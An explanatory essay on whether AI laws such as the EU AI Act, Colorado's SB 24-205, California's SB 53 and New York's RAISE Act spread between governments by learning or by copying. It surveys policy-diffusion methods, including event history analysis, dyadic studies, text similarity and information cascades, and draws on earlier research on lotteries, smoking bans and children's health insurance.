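# Whether the spread of AI laws among states and countries reflects learning or copying

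## What does it mean for a law to spread by learning or by copying?

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. Political scientists have traced it in smoking bans, lotteries, welfare benefits and the sale of state companies, and can now study it in AI law. The European Union and Colorado adopted AI laws in 2024, California and New York followed in 2025, and many other American states and several countries have considered bills that resemble one of these four laws. The bills may resemble earlier laws because lawmakers studied how those laws worked and acted on what they found. Lawmakers may also have copied the wording, accepted a lobbyist's draft, or given way to outside pressure.

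### States as laboratories

The usual American image for governments that learn from one another is the laboratory, which comes from a Supreme Court case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma declared making ice for sale a public business, like supplying gas or water, and required a licence to enter it. Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts that Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the Court took his side and barred Oklahoma from enforcing it. In his 1932 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that one "courageous State" could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and test new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country.

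Brandeis wanted the Court to let Oklahoma go ahead. In that passage, he was not concerned with whether anyone else would study the outcome. Later writers have added that part. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes states that take up new ideas, try them out, learn from each other and repair early failures. This fuller form of the image assumes that a state's experiment produces results people elsewhere can observe, and that lawmakers elsewhere look at those results before they act.

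Even in the ice case, it is hard to tell whether the second assumption held. Brandeis cited some results, including 17 years of earlier, looser regulation of Oklahoma's ice plants and evidence that service had improved after 1925. He added in a footnote that Arkansas had passed a similar law in 1929 and that similar bills had appeared in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas, but he gave no reasons there for any of them. Arkansas legislators had four years to watch Oklahoma and may have done so, or they may simply have liked the statute or heard from ice companies, whose hostility to competition Brandeis documented at length.

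### Four mechanisms

Researchers usually sort such reasons into four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) applies them to antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities, and *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) to the spread of free markets and democracy between countries.

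Learning means drawing on what happened when other governments tried a policy. A city council learns if it bans smoking in restaurants after seeing that restaurants kept their customers in towns with a ban. Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means adopting a law because a respected or similar government has it, whatever its results. A small town emulates if it passes the same ban because it wants to look as modern as a nearby big city that has one. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

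Competition means adopting or weakening a law to gain business from other places or avoid losing it to them. For example, a town council is competing when it shelves a smoking ban for fear that diners will drive to the next town. Mallinson and colleagues note that state legislators often argue for a new policy by pointing to rival states, especially neighboring ones.

Coercion means adopting or dropping a law under pressure from a more powerful government. American states raised their drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money. The Constitution limits what one state can do to another, so pressure on states comes mostly from the federal government. Between countries, pressure can come through lenders such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which attach conditions to their loans. But Simmons and colleagues cite research in which governments often took IMF loans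 because they wanted an outsider to impose the conditions, which is hardly coercion.

Shipan and Volden argue that the mechanism matters because learning about effective policies tends to produce good laws, while a government that merely imitates may end up with a law that does not suit it. That seems right as a tendency, though a small state could do well by copying a thoroughly tested statute word for word. Shipan and Volden also concede that the mechanisms are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A smoking ban in a neighbouring city gives a council something to learn from and also changes its economic calculations, so researchers need special methods to tell the motives apart.

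### Channels, shared problems and shared sources

Model bills and lobbying are channels through which any of the four mechanisms can work, rather than mechanisms themselves. A model bill is a ready-made draft that a company, advocacy group or association offers to lawmakers in several places. Its drafters may have included what they learned from another state's experience. A legislator may introduce it because California has something similar, or because a company has hinted that it will otherwise move jobs elsewhere.

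As local smoking rules grew stricter, the tobacco industry used coercion by pressing for state laws that would override them, according to Shipan and Volden. Mallinson and colleagues report that technology companies have also lobbied states for favorable rules, such as protection from customers' privacy lawsuits. Advocacy groups lobby states too. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of the state's SB 53, lists three of them as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Such a listing helps establish where a bill came from, but not why a majority voted for it.

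Governments can also pass similar laws without influencing one another, for instance because they face the same problem at the same time. Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, which a researcher has to rule out before calling a pattern diffusion. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) offers an example close to AI law. It compares the public lists in which governments disclose their own AI systems, and finds that the lists share a core of descriptive fields. It finds no sign that the designs converged over time, and no clear clustering by region. The paper notes that the similarities may come from common administrative problems, widely circulating norms, or the limited vocabulary for describing AI. To name a mechanism, a researcher needs evidence of a link between the adopters,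 such as a borrowed template or a record of why officials chose a design.

Two laws may also look alike because both draw on a third. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, counts at least nineteen American states with comprehensive privacy laws passed since 2018. Most of them regulate automated decisions or profiling in terms that echo the GDPR. Colorado's AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), then defined the decisions it covered as those with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". That wording could just as well have come from American privacy statutes already enacted as from the EU AI Act.

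### What counts as learning

Under Shipan and Volden's broad definition of learning, lawmakers ask how a policy passed elsewhere, whether it worked, and what its political consequences were. The answers become available at different times, and some are more useful than others to someone who wants a law that works.

Learning from results means adopting, changing or rejecting a law because of evidence about what it did elsewhere. This is possible only after the law has been in force somewhere long enough for someone to measure its effects. Such evidence eventually existed for antismoking rules, and Shipan and Volden could cite studies in which the rules reduced smoking without costing restaurants income.

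Political learning means drawing lessons from how a law fared politically elsewhere, in votes, vetoes, lobbying and lawsuits. Legislators can draw these lessons from a fight over a bill, even if it never becomes law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which, as Kohler describes it, would have imposed a duty on developers of the most advanced AI models to avoid causing catastrophic harm. A legislator in another state who studied the veto and then wrote a milder bill would have learned in this way.

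Drafting lessons can come even earlier, before any results exist, when lawmakers correct a text because readers elsewhere found gaps or unworkable wording. New York's RAISE Act comes close to an example, except that the criticism came from the state's own governor. When Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments that followed met her concerns by aligning the act with California's law. But the episode would look much the same from the outside if New York had only wanted to match a bigger state.

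Whether AI laws have spread by learning depends heavily on what counts as learning. If lessons from votes, vetoes and published drafts count, learning is easy to find, because these have been plentiful since 2023. Learning from the results of earlier laws is a far stricter test. The idea of states as laboratories depends on this second kind of learning, because a lawmaker who studies only the politics may produce a bill that passes easily and achieves little.

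The spread of AI laws also doesn't show that they work. Researchers sometimes take wide adoption without later repeal as a sign that a policy has succeeded. Shipan and Volden consider this inference more appropriate for policies that turn out to be clear successes, both politically and in their effects. AI laws have no such record yet, and Colorado has already repealed one of the best known.

### Four laws and their dates

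The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets rules for general-purpose models, and places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that high-risk systems are those used in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or built into products already covered by EU safety law. The act binds companies that provide, import or distribute AI systems on the EU market and organisations that use them, and Cooley (2026) notes that it applies to them globally. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

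Colorado's SB 24-205 covered high-risk AI systems too, which it tied to consequential decisions about a person, such as hiring or lending. It required developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These duties never took effect. The state delayed their start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, and repealed them that May after a long dispute over their cost to business. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the high-risk category. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes duties to document automated decision tools, tell people when a tool is in use, and offer human review of adverse decisions on request.

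California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, meaning AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), it mainly binds large frontier developers, who must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The state senate passed the bill in a final vote on 13 September 2025, by 29 to 8 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

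New York's amended RAISE Act covers frontier models under the same computing threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and gives all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The legislature amended the act through a New York procedure called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor as a condition of signing, and a follow-up bill then enacts them.

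| Date | Place | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | EU | AI Act still awaits final adoption | Mallinson and colleagues |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado | Governor signs SB 24-205 | Colorado General Assembly |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | CMS |
| 2 February 2025 | EU | First bans begin to apply | CMS |
| June 2025 | New York | Legislature passes the RAISE Act | MultiState |
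| 2 August 2025 | EU | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | CMS |
| 29 September 2025 | California | SB 53 becomes law | LegiScan |
| 19 December 2025 | New York | Governor signs the RAISE Act, subject to agreed changes | MultiState |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 27 March 2026 | New York | Governor signs the chapter amendment | Davis Wright Tremaine |
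| 14 May 2026 | Colorado | Governor signs SB 26-189, which replaces SB 24-205 | Colorado General Assembly |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus enters into force; first high-risk rules now due 2 December 2027 | Cooley, CMS |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Duties under SB 26-189 due to begin | Colorado General Assembly |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act due to take effect | New York State Senate |

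As of early December 2026, companies have to follow only SB 53 and several parts of the AI Act, including the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and some transparency duties. One of those transparency duties covers AI systems that deal directly with people, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties of either the AI Act or SB 24-205. Lawmakers who borrowed from those duties, or decided against them, could learn from the politics and the drafting, but not from results. New York was in much the same position with SB 53, since Hochul reached her agreement with the legislature about two weeks before California's law took effect.

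## How can researchers tell learning from copying?

Researchers cannot directly observe how legislators make decisions, so they rely on the dates when legislatures acted, the wording they passed and the records of who drafted it. They can often show that one state's choice affected another's, but it is harder to establish why. Gilardi (2010) wrote that studies usually could not separate learning, competition and emulation convincingly, and called learning "a particularly elusive hypothesis".

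### Dates of adoption

The standard method, event history analysis, uses the dates of events to study what makes them more likely to happen. Biologists and sociologists used it before political scientists did. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) applied it to state laws. Until then, researchers had mostly explained a new law either by conditions inside the state or by what its neighbours had done. When two neighbouring states start lotteries a year apart, one may have influenced the other, but both may also have run short of money.

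The analyst first lists the risk set, the states that could still adopt the law in a given year. Berry and Berry followed the 48 contiguous states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first of these lotteries, until 1986. Each state has one row of data, called a state-year, for every year that it begins without a lottery. The row gets a 1 if the state adopts a lottery that year and a 0 if it does not, and the state drops out of the data after adopting. Their main analysis had 857 state-years, about 3% of which were adoptions.

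Next the analyst adds to each row the factors that might have affected adoption. For lotteries, these included the state's finances and average income in the previous year, the share of religious fundamentalists in its population, whether an election for governor was due, and how many bordering states already had a lottery. A regression then estimates how each factor changes the hazard rate, the probability that a state without a lottery adopts one in that year. Because the regression includes the state's own circumstances, the estimated effect of neighbours should shrink towards zero if neighbouring states merely resemble each other.

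The effect stayed above zero. In a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficient for each additional neighbour with a lottery was 0.27. For a state with a 3% chance of adopting in a given year, one more such neighbour would raise the chance to about 5.4%.

Berry and Berry offered several reasons why a state might be more likely to adopt a lottery if its neighbours have one. Officials can learn from how a neighbour's lottery turns out. A lottery next door also makes one easier to defend to sceptical voters, and makes other voters want one. And people near the border can cross it to buy tickets, which takes money out of their own state. The first reason is learning and the last is competition, but both add to the same coefficient, so the analysis can't separate them.

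Event history analysis also codes adoption as yes or no. A state that copied its neighbour's statute and one that rewrote it from scratch both get a 1, and a later repeal does not appear at all. The small number of AI laws is another problem. The lottery data contained about 27 adoptions, which is few for an equation with seven explanatory variables. Only a handful of states have passed a frontier AI law or anything like Colorado's first act, so a similar regression on AI laws would show very little.

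### Pairs of states

To test for learning, researchers have to account for how well the earlier law performed, which they can do by studying pairs of states. The data have one row per year for each ordered pair, with state A as the possible model and state B as the possible follower, so fifty states produce 2,450 rows a year. Each row records whether B moved its policy towards A's that year, how well A's policy had done by then, how alike the two states are in wealth, politics and location, and B's own circumstances. If B follows A more often when A's policy has succeeded, even among pairs that are equally alike, learning becomes a better explanation than emulation.

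The result of a test for learning depends on how the researcher defines success. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, mention one study in which success meant insuring more needy children at low cost, and another in which it meant that the politicians who passed a policy did better at the next election. The first measure tests for learning from results, and the second tests for political learning.

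The method has weaknesses even where good measures of success exist. If ten states already have the same law, a state that adopts it becomes more like all ten at once, and the data do not show which of them its legislators had in mind. Success can also coincide with prestige. A rich state with a capable civil service may run its programmes well and be widely admired, so that other states copy its successful policies without looking at the results. Controlling for wealth only partly addresses this problem.

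The method fails earlier for Colorado's first AI act, because the act's duties never took effect and researchers would have no data on whether it succeeded.

### Patterns that arise without influence

Even the claim that states influenced each other at all is less secure than the regressions make it seem. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) built a mathematical model in which governments know where a new policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. Each government can try the policy in the first period and reconsider in the second. In one version, governments learn only from their own trials, while in the other they also see what happened elsewhere. They showed that the two versions produce such similar outcomes that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from states acting entirely alone.

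*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) made a similar point with a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid, all of which start with the worse of two policies. In one version, the states judge a policy only by their own experience, and in the other they rely mainly on their neighbours' experience. After ten rounds, Adam ran a regression of the kind diffusion researchers use, which tests whether a state is more likely to hold a policy when more of its neighbours hold it. The regression gave the right answer for both versions as long as the states could observe a policy's effects exactly. When Adam made their information noisy, the regression found a significant neighbour effect among states that ignored their neighbours. Many of them had switched to the better policy on their own by then, and on a small map such states are bound to sit next to each other.

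Adam suggests looking for reversals instead. In simulations with noisy information, states that learned only from themselves reversed an earlier decision in 4 of 4,900 cases. Among states that watched their neighbours, more than 60% did so at least once. A reversal without a change of party is therefore better evidence of outside influence than a geographic cluster. However, the simulated states choose policies only by how well they work, while a real legislature can also reverse itself because the industry it regulated has begun to lobby more effectively.

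There is also confusion about what the usual indicators measure. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 studies published between 1990 and 2012 and counted how often researchers had used each indicator for each mechanism.

| Indicator | Used for learning | Used for emulation | Used for competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar position in a network, such as trade | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic closeness | 10 | 11 | 3 |
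| Membership of the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy elsewhere | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade between the places | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Researchers have used closeness, including a shared border, as a sign of learning about as often as a sign of emulation. Two researchers could therefore run the same regression on the same data and publish opposite conclusions. Maggetti and Gilardi argue that a valid measure of learning has to include information about whether the policy succeeded, but only 18 of the 47 indicators researchers used for learning included it. When a study reports that states learned from their neighbours, readers can check whether it measured any results.

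### Comparing texts

Wording is closer to what legislators actually did than a date is. Two measures are common, and both are easy to work out by hand on a pair of invented clauses:

- Clause 1: deployers must test all hiring tools
- Clause 2: large deployers must test new hiring tools annually

Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in two texts. The analyst multiplies each word's count in one text by its count in the other, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two texts' lengths. A text's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared word counts. A score of 0 means that the texts have no words in common, and 1 means that they use the same words in the same proportions. The two clauses share five words, and every word occurs once, so the sum of products is 5. Clause 1 has six words and clause 2 has eight, so their lengths are √6 and √8,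 and the similarity is 5 / (√6 × √8), or about 0.72.

The partial fuzzy ratio compares characters instead of words. A program slides the shorter text along the longer one and finds the stretch of equal length that matches it best. The score is 100 × 2M/T, where M is the number of characters, including spaces, that match in the same order, and T is the total number of characters in both pieces. Clause 1 has 36 characters. The best stretch of clause 2 is "deployers must test new hiring tools", which also has 36, and everything in it matches except "new". M is therefore 33 and T is 72, which gives a score of about 92 out of 100.

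The second score, the partial fuzzy ratio, is much higher because it ignores the words around the matching stretch. This makes it good at finding a borrowed passage inside a long bill. But it barely reflects clause 2's exemptions for small deployers and every tool already in use, the differences a deployer's lawyer would care about most. Cosine similarity ignores word order, so "a state may overrule a city" and "a city may overrule a state" get a perfect score of 1.

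Ordinary legal language makes both measures less reliable. *Understanding State Lawmaking* (Stramp, 2014), which compares bills from all fifty states, gives the example of clauses that set when an act takes effect. Hundreds of bills may contain the same clause without having any policy in common. Stramp therefore excluded very common phrases, divided the bills into sections, and compared the sections with an algorithm that geneticists use on DNA. The algorithm raises the score for matching sequences, lowers it for mismatches, and allows gaps where one text has extra words. A human reader still has to check the matches. For AI bills, it is also sensible to measure how similar two unrelated bills on the same subject are, since both will contain many phrases like "artificial intelligence system".

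Even when a measure correctly identifies a copied passage, legislators may still have learned something. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, used cosine similarity on nearly 400 bills and treated the choice of a policy and the choice of its wording as separate decisions. In their account, a state first takes up an idea through learning, competition or emulation, then decides how much of an earlier text to borrow. They write that exact copying means, at best, that lawmakers deliberately judged the text right for their state and, at worst, that they did not think about it. A legislature that has studied a law for years and found that it works has good reason to keep every word, especially if courts have already settled what the words mean.

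Learning can also leave no shared text. Legislators who read that a law failed elsewhere may write a different one, or may decide against having a law. Researchers can detect some of the learning that produces a different law by comparing provisions instead of words. Das and Guha did this for governments' public lists of their AI systems, recording which of 23 kinds of information each list asked for. Two lists could then count as similar even if they had no sentence in common. But comparing texts can't detect cases where legislators learned from a failed law and decided not to introduce a bill.

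### Tracing the draft

A match between two bills also does not show where the wording began. Stramp found close matches in more than a dozen other states for an Indiana provision on transferring a guardianship when a person moves to another state. A search outside the data showed that the provision came from the Uniform Law Commission, which has members from every state and drafts laws for all of them to use. The texts alone could have suggested that these states had copied Indiana or each other.

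To trace a draft, a researcher collects every dated version of a bill, along with any earlier model bill, and finds the earliest text that contains the passage. The researcher then looks for a link between the two places. Committee analyses, lobbying disclosures, emails and interviews may show how the passage travelled, and Das and Guha add technical assistance and membership of professional networks as possible links. The researcher can also look for the evidence that each explanation would have left. If legislators learned from results, someone must have had those results before the vote, and there may be a memo or an amendment based on them. If a company supplied the text, a draft older than the bill should exist.

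Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, writes that such research has to establish that diffusion took place and also tell the mechanisms apart. Tracing is usually better at the first task, since even a legislator who quotes a study in a hearing may have made up their mind long before. Berry and Berry warned that by the time researchers interview officials, those responsible for an early law have often left or no longer remember it reliably. Tracing is also slow, so it produces a few well-documented cases and no estimate of how common each mechanism is.

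Experiments offer a way around the problem of motive. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, gave city officials short descriptions of other cities' housing policies and offered them more information. Because the researchers decided what each official read, they could separate the effect of a policy's success from the effect of its adoption by members of the official's own party. Both made officials more willing to learn about policies they were ideologically inclined to oppose, but an official who wants to read more about a policy may still not vote for it.

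### How a run of adoptions can mean little

When many states pass similar laws, each law is not necessarily a separate endorsement. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that even rational actors who want to make the right choice can enter an information cascade, in which later actors follow earlier ones and ignore their own information.

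In a simple model, states decide one after another whether to adopt a law that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each state studies the question and reaches a private judgment that is right with probability 0.7. It can see earlier states' choices but not their private judgments. If the evidence on both sides is equal, it tosses a coin.

Assume that the law is in fact good. (If it is bad, the same calculation applies with the choices reversed.) The first state has only its own judgment to go on, so it adopts the law with probability 0.7. The second state can infer the first one's judgment from its choice. If its own judgment agrees, it does the same. If not, it has one judgment on each side and tosses the coin. After two states, there are three possibilities:

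- Both adopt: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- Both reject: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- They choose differently: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

The first two states both adopt with probability 0.595 if the law is good and 0.195 if it is bad, so a third state that sees two adoptions puts the odds that the law is good at about 3 to 1. A negative judgment of its own lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours adoption, so the third state adopts the law whatever it privately thinks. The fourth state knows this, so it learns nothing from the third state's choice and is in the same position, as is every state after it. Two rejections start a run of rejections in the same way.

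If the first two states choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third state is in the same position as the first. The same probabilities apply to each new pair of states, so a run eventually forms on the wrong choice with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. Runs also begin quickly, since the chance that none has begun after ten states is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

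If 11 states instead judged independently and went with the majority, they would err only when five or fewer of them were right, which happens about 8% of the time. In the cascade, later states add nothing to what the first two revealed, however many join. Someone who sees forty adoptions in a row can be about 75% confident that the law is good, while a single state that studied the law alone would be 70% confident. Each state therefore still does better by following, but the other states lose the benefit of its judgment. So a run of adoptions by rational followers can carry very little information about whether a law is good.

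A respected leader makes this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed actor moves first, the second follows immediately, and all the decisions then reflect the first actor's judgment. Other states might well regard California as better informed about AI than they are. If so, a dozen laws modelled on California's could provide little more evidence than California's alone.

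Such runs are fragile, however, because they rest on so little evidence. With the probabilities above, a public report against the law would make the next state consult its own judgment again, even if such a report were right only 57% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private judgments are right 75% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 actors without public information ends on the correct choice in 81% of cases. With an average of ten public signals spread over the sequence, the figure rises to 98%. They also describe a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing to 60% in two years because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

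The model leaves out much that matters for legislation. Legislators can read each other's hearings and committee reports, and if later states could see all the earlier private judgments, enough contrary judgments would eventually end a run of wrong decisions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory, note that observing others can also pool information efficiently. A law that suits one state may be wrong for another, so there may be no single right answer. States may also value uniformity itself, because it spares companies the cost of complying with several different rules. Still, the model shows that the number of adoptions is poor evidence that anyone has checked the results, though it does not show that AI laws have spread in a cascade.

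### A checklist for AI laws

With few adoptions and hardly any measured results, statistical methods alone will not explain why AI laws resemble one another. Six questions can help researchers judge whether an individual law reflects learning or copying.

1. Did results exist before adoption? The dates that matter are when the earlier law's duties began to apply and when someone first measured their effects. The date of signature is irrelevant. If the later vote came before there was anything to measure, legislators can at most have drawn political or drafting lessons.

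2. Did lawmakers cite the results? A committee report that names a particular failure, or gives a figure, is real evidence of learning. A remark that another state already has such a law fits emulation just as well. If nobody mentions any results, that counts only weakly against learning, because staff may have read an evaluation that never came up in public.

3. Did provisions change in the direction the results suggest? If an evaluation found that employers ignored a duty to notify job applicants, one would expect the next state to add a penalty or to drop the duty. It is best to write down the expected change before reading the later bill, because almost any amendment can look like a lesson afterwards. Results and lobbying may also point in the same direction, in which case the change alone does not show which of them was responsible.

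4. Do errors travel with the text? According to Hansen and colleagues, Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it referred to the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that supplies drafts to state lawmakers. An inherited error like this is strong evidence of copying, and suggests that nobody checked that passage carefully. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the bill, which legislators may have debated at length.

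5. Who supplied the draft? The earliest version of a passage may come from another state, a company, an advocacy group or a body like the Uniform Law Commission. It is then worth asking what the drafters knew about how earlier laws had worked.

6. Does adoption follow party or peers? DellaVigna and Kim, two economists, find that in the last two decades states have tended to adopt the policies of states under the same party's control, even after accounting for what voters prefer. If AI laws spread along party lines however well they perform, learning from results is an unlikely explanation. If states instead follow others with similar economies and similar problems, learning becomes more plausible, but Maggetti and Gilardi warn that following similar states is not adequate evidence of it. It would be more convincing if states took up the laws that had worked among those of their peers, and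 passed over the ones that had not.

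## What did research on earlier laws find?

Governments sometimes learn from the results of each other's laws. The clearest evidence comes from policies whose results were easy to count, such as health insurance for children. Researchers have also found legislatures copying bills nearly word for word. Since about 2000, states have tended to follow other states run by the same party. These findings come from different laws and different methods, so nobody has yet compared the roles of learning and copying across laws in general.

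### Policies with visible results

In the late 1990s American states set up programmes, with federal support, to insure children from poor families. Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) compared pairs of states to study the changes they made to these programmes between 1998 and 2001. It found that a state was more likely to follow another state's programme if that programme had worked. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) cites this as a case of officials learning how to insure poor children cost-effectively.

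States also tended to follow others with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply their neighbours. Success elsewhere mattered most for changes that made a programme cheaper and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. However, legislators who had already decided to spend less may have used some of the evidence from other states to justify that decision.

States had an unusually good opportunity to learn from each other in this case, because many were running programmes with the same aim at the same time, and officials had an obvious way to compare them: the share of poor children without insurance. But a study of pairs of states can't show that any official looked at those figures.

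An experiment in Brazil comes closer to showing this. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association of local governments. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend its convention and invited them to an optional 45-minute session about trials in which reminder letters had increased tax payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. In the control group 32% did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

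Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the probability of adoption by about four points. Mayors who could not run again responded much like those who could, which makes it less likely that they were only seeking votes. The session also had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which might have spread too if the session had merely reminded mayors that tax collection matters.

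Still, reminder letters are cheap, simple and unlikely to cause partisan conflict. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then buy the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, paying with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further if the trial was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found little sign that officials dismissed results for contradicting their earlier beliefs.

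These mayors valued evidence, and some acted on it once they had it, so Hjort and colleagues ask why they hadn't found it on their own. One reason may be that reading research takes time and staff, which some governments have much more of than others.

### Staff and the capacity to learn

Shipan and Volden followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. They built separate measures for learning, imitation, competition and coercion, and tested each mechanism alone, then all four together in one model. The last column of the table shows that joint model's coefficients as changes in the odds that a city adopts a restriction in a given year.

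| Mechanism | Situation | Change in odds, tested alone | Change in odds, all four together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's population live in cities with the restriction | +49% | +38% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the restriction | about +200% | +58% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people, relative to the city's size, live in nearby cities without the restriction | −33% | −26% |
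| Coercion | The state has a similar law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | State law bars cities from acting | −94% | −94% |

Imitation looked strongest when researchers tested it alone. Its effect shrank sharply once they accounted for how many people elsewhere in the state already lived under a restriction. Much of the apparent imitation may therefore have been learning.

Shipan and Volden also looked at timing. A city that only wants to resemble its bigger neighbour has no reason to wait for results, so imitation should happen quickly or not at all. When they used other cities' policies from two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

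Larger cities appeared to learn more. For each additional percentage point of the state's population living under a restriction, the odds of adoption rose by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. A bigger neighbour's restriction raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger one, and the effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. Shipan and Volden had expected this pattern because larger cities tend to have bigger and more professional governments.

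The study's measure of learning is weak because it counts people living under a restriction without measuring whether they smoked less. Shipan and Volden call this an "opportunity to learn". A long statewide campaign by health groups could produce the same pattern, and their results contain hints of such campaigns. Cities passed more restrictions in states where a larger share of lobbyists worked for tobacco companies, possibly because health campaigners had given up on the state legislature and turned to city governments.

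Many governments can also adopt a policy at around the same time for reasons unrelated to its results. Shipan and Volden give the example of North Carolina, which decided to block new local smoking rules, with the block taking effect three months later. Local governments passed 89 rules in those three months, compared with 16 before then.

Research on state legislatures also suggests that their capacity affects how well they learn from other governments. Political scientists call a legislature professional if it has long sessions, plenty of staff and well-paid members. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether city smoking laws encouraged states to act or reduced the pressure on them to do so. They found that more professional state governments were better at learning from what their cities had done.

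Less professional legislatures copy more text. Hansen and colleagues studied 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and compared each state's law with the most similar law from an earlier adopter. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, they predict that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower than the same kind of law in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap is 14 points. Spending on staff seemed to matter more than session length or salaries, but that result was no longer statistically significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions.

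Two of their examples help show what the scores mean. Indiana's safe haven law, which covers infants whose parents give them up, scored 71 against the Texas law. Indiana kept much of the Texas law's wording but changed the age rule and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law, on deadly force in self-defence, scored 88 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work, a large change in substance that took few words.

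Copying can also produce a law that nobody has tried. Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act combined a provision from South Carolina law with one from Texas law. Together, the provisions allowed businesses to discriminate legally against gay and transgender people, and Indiana's legislators soon had to amend the act.

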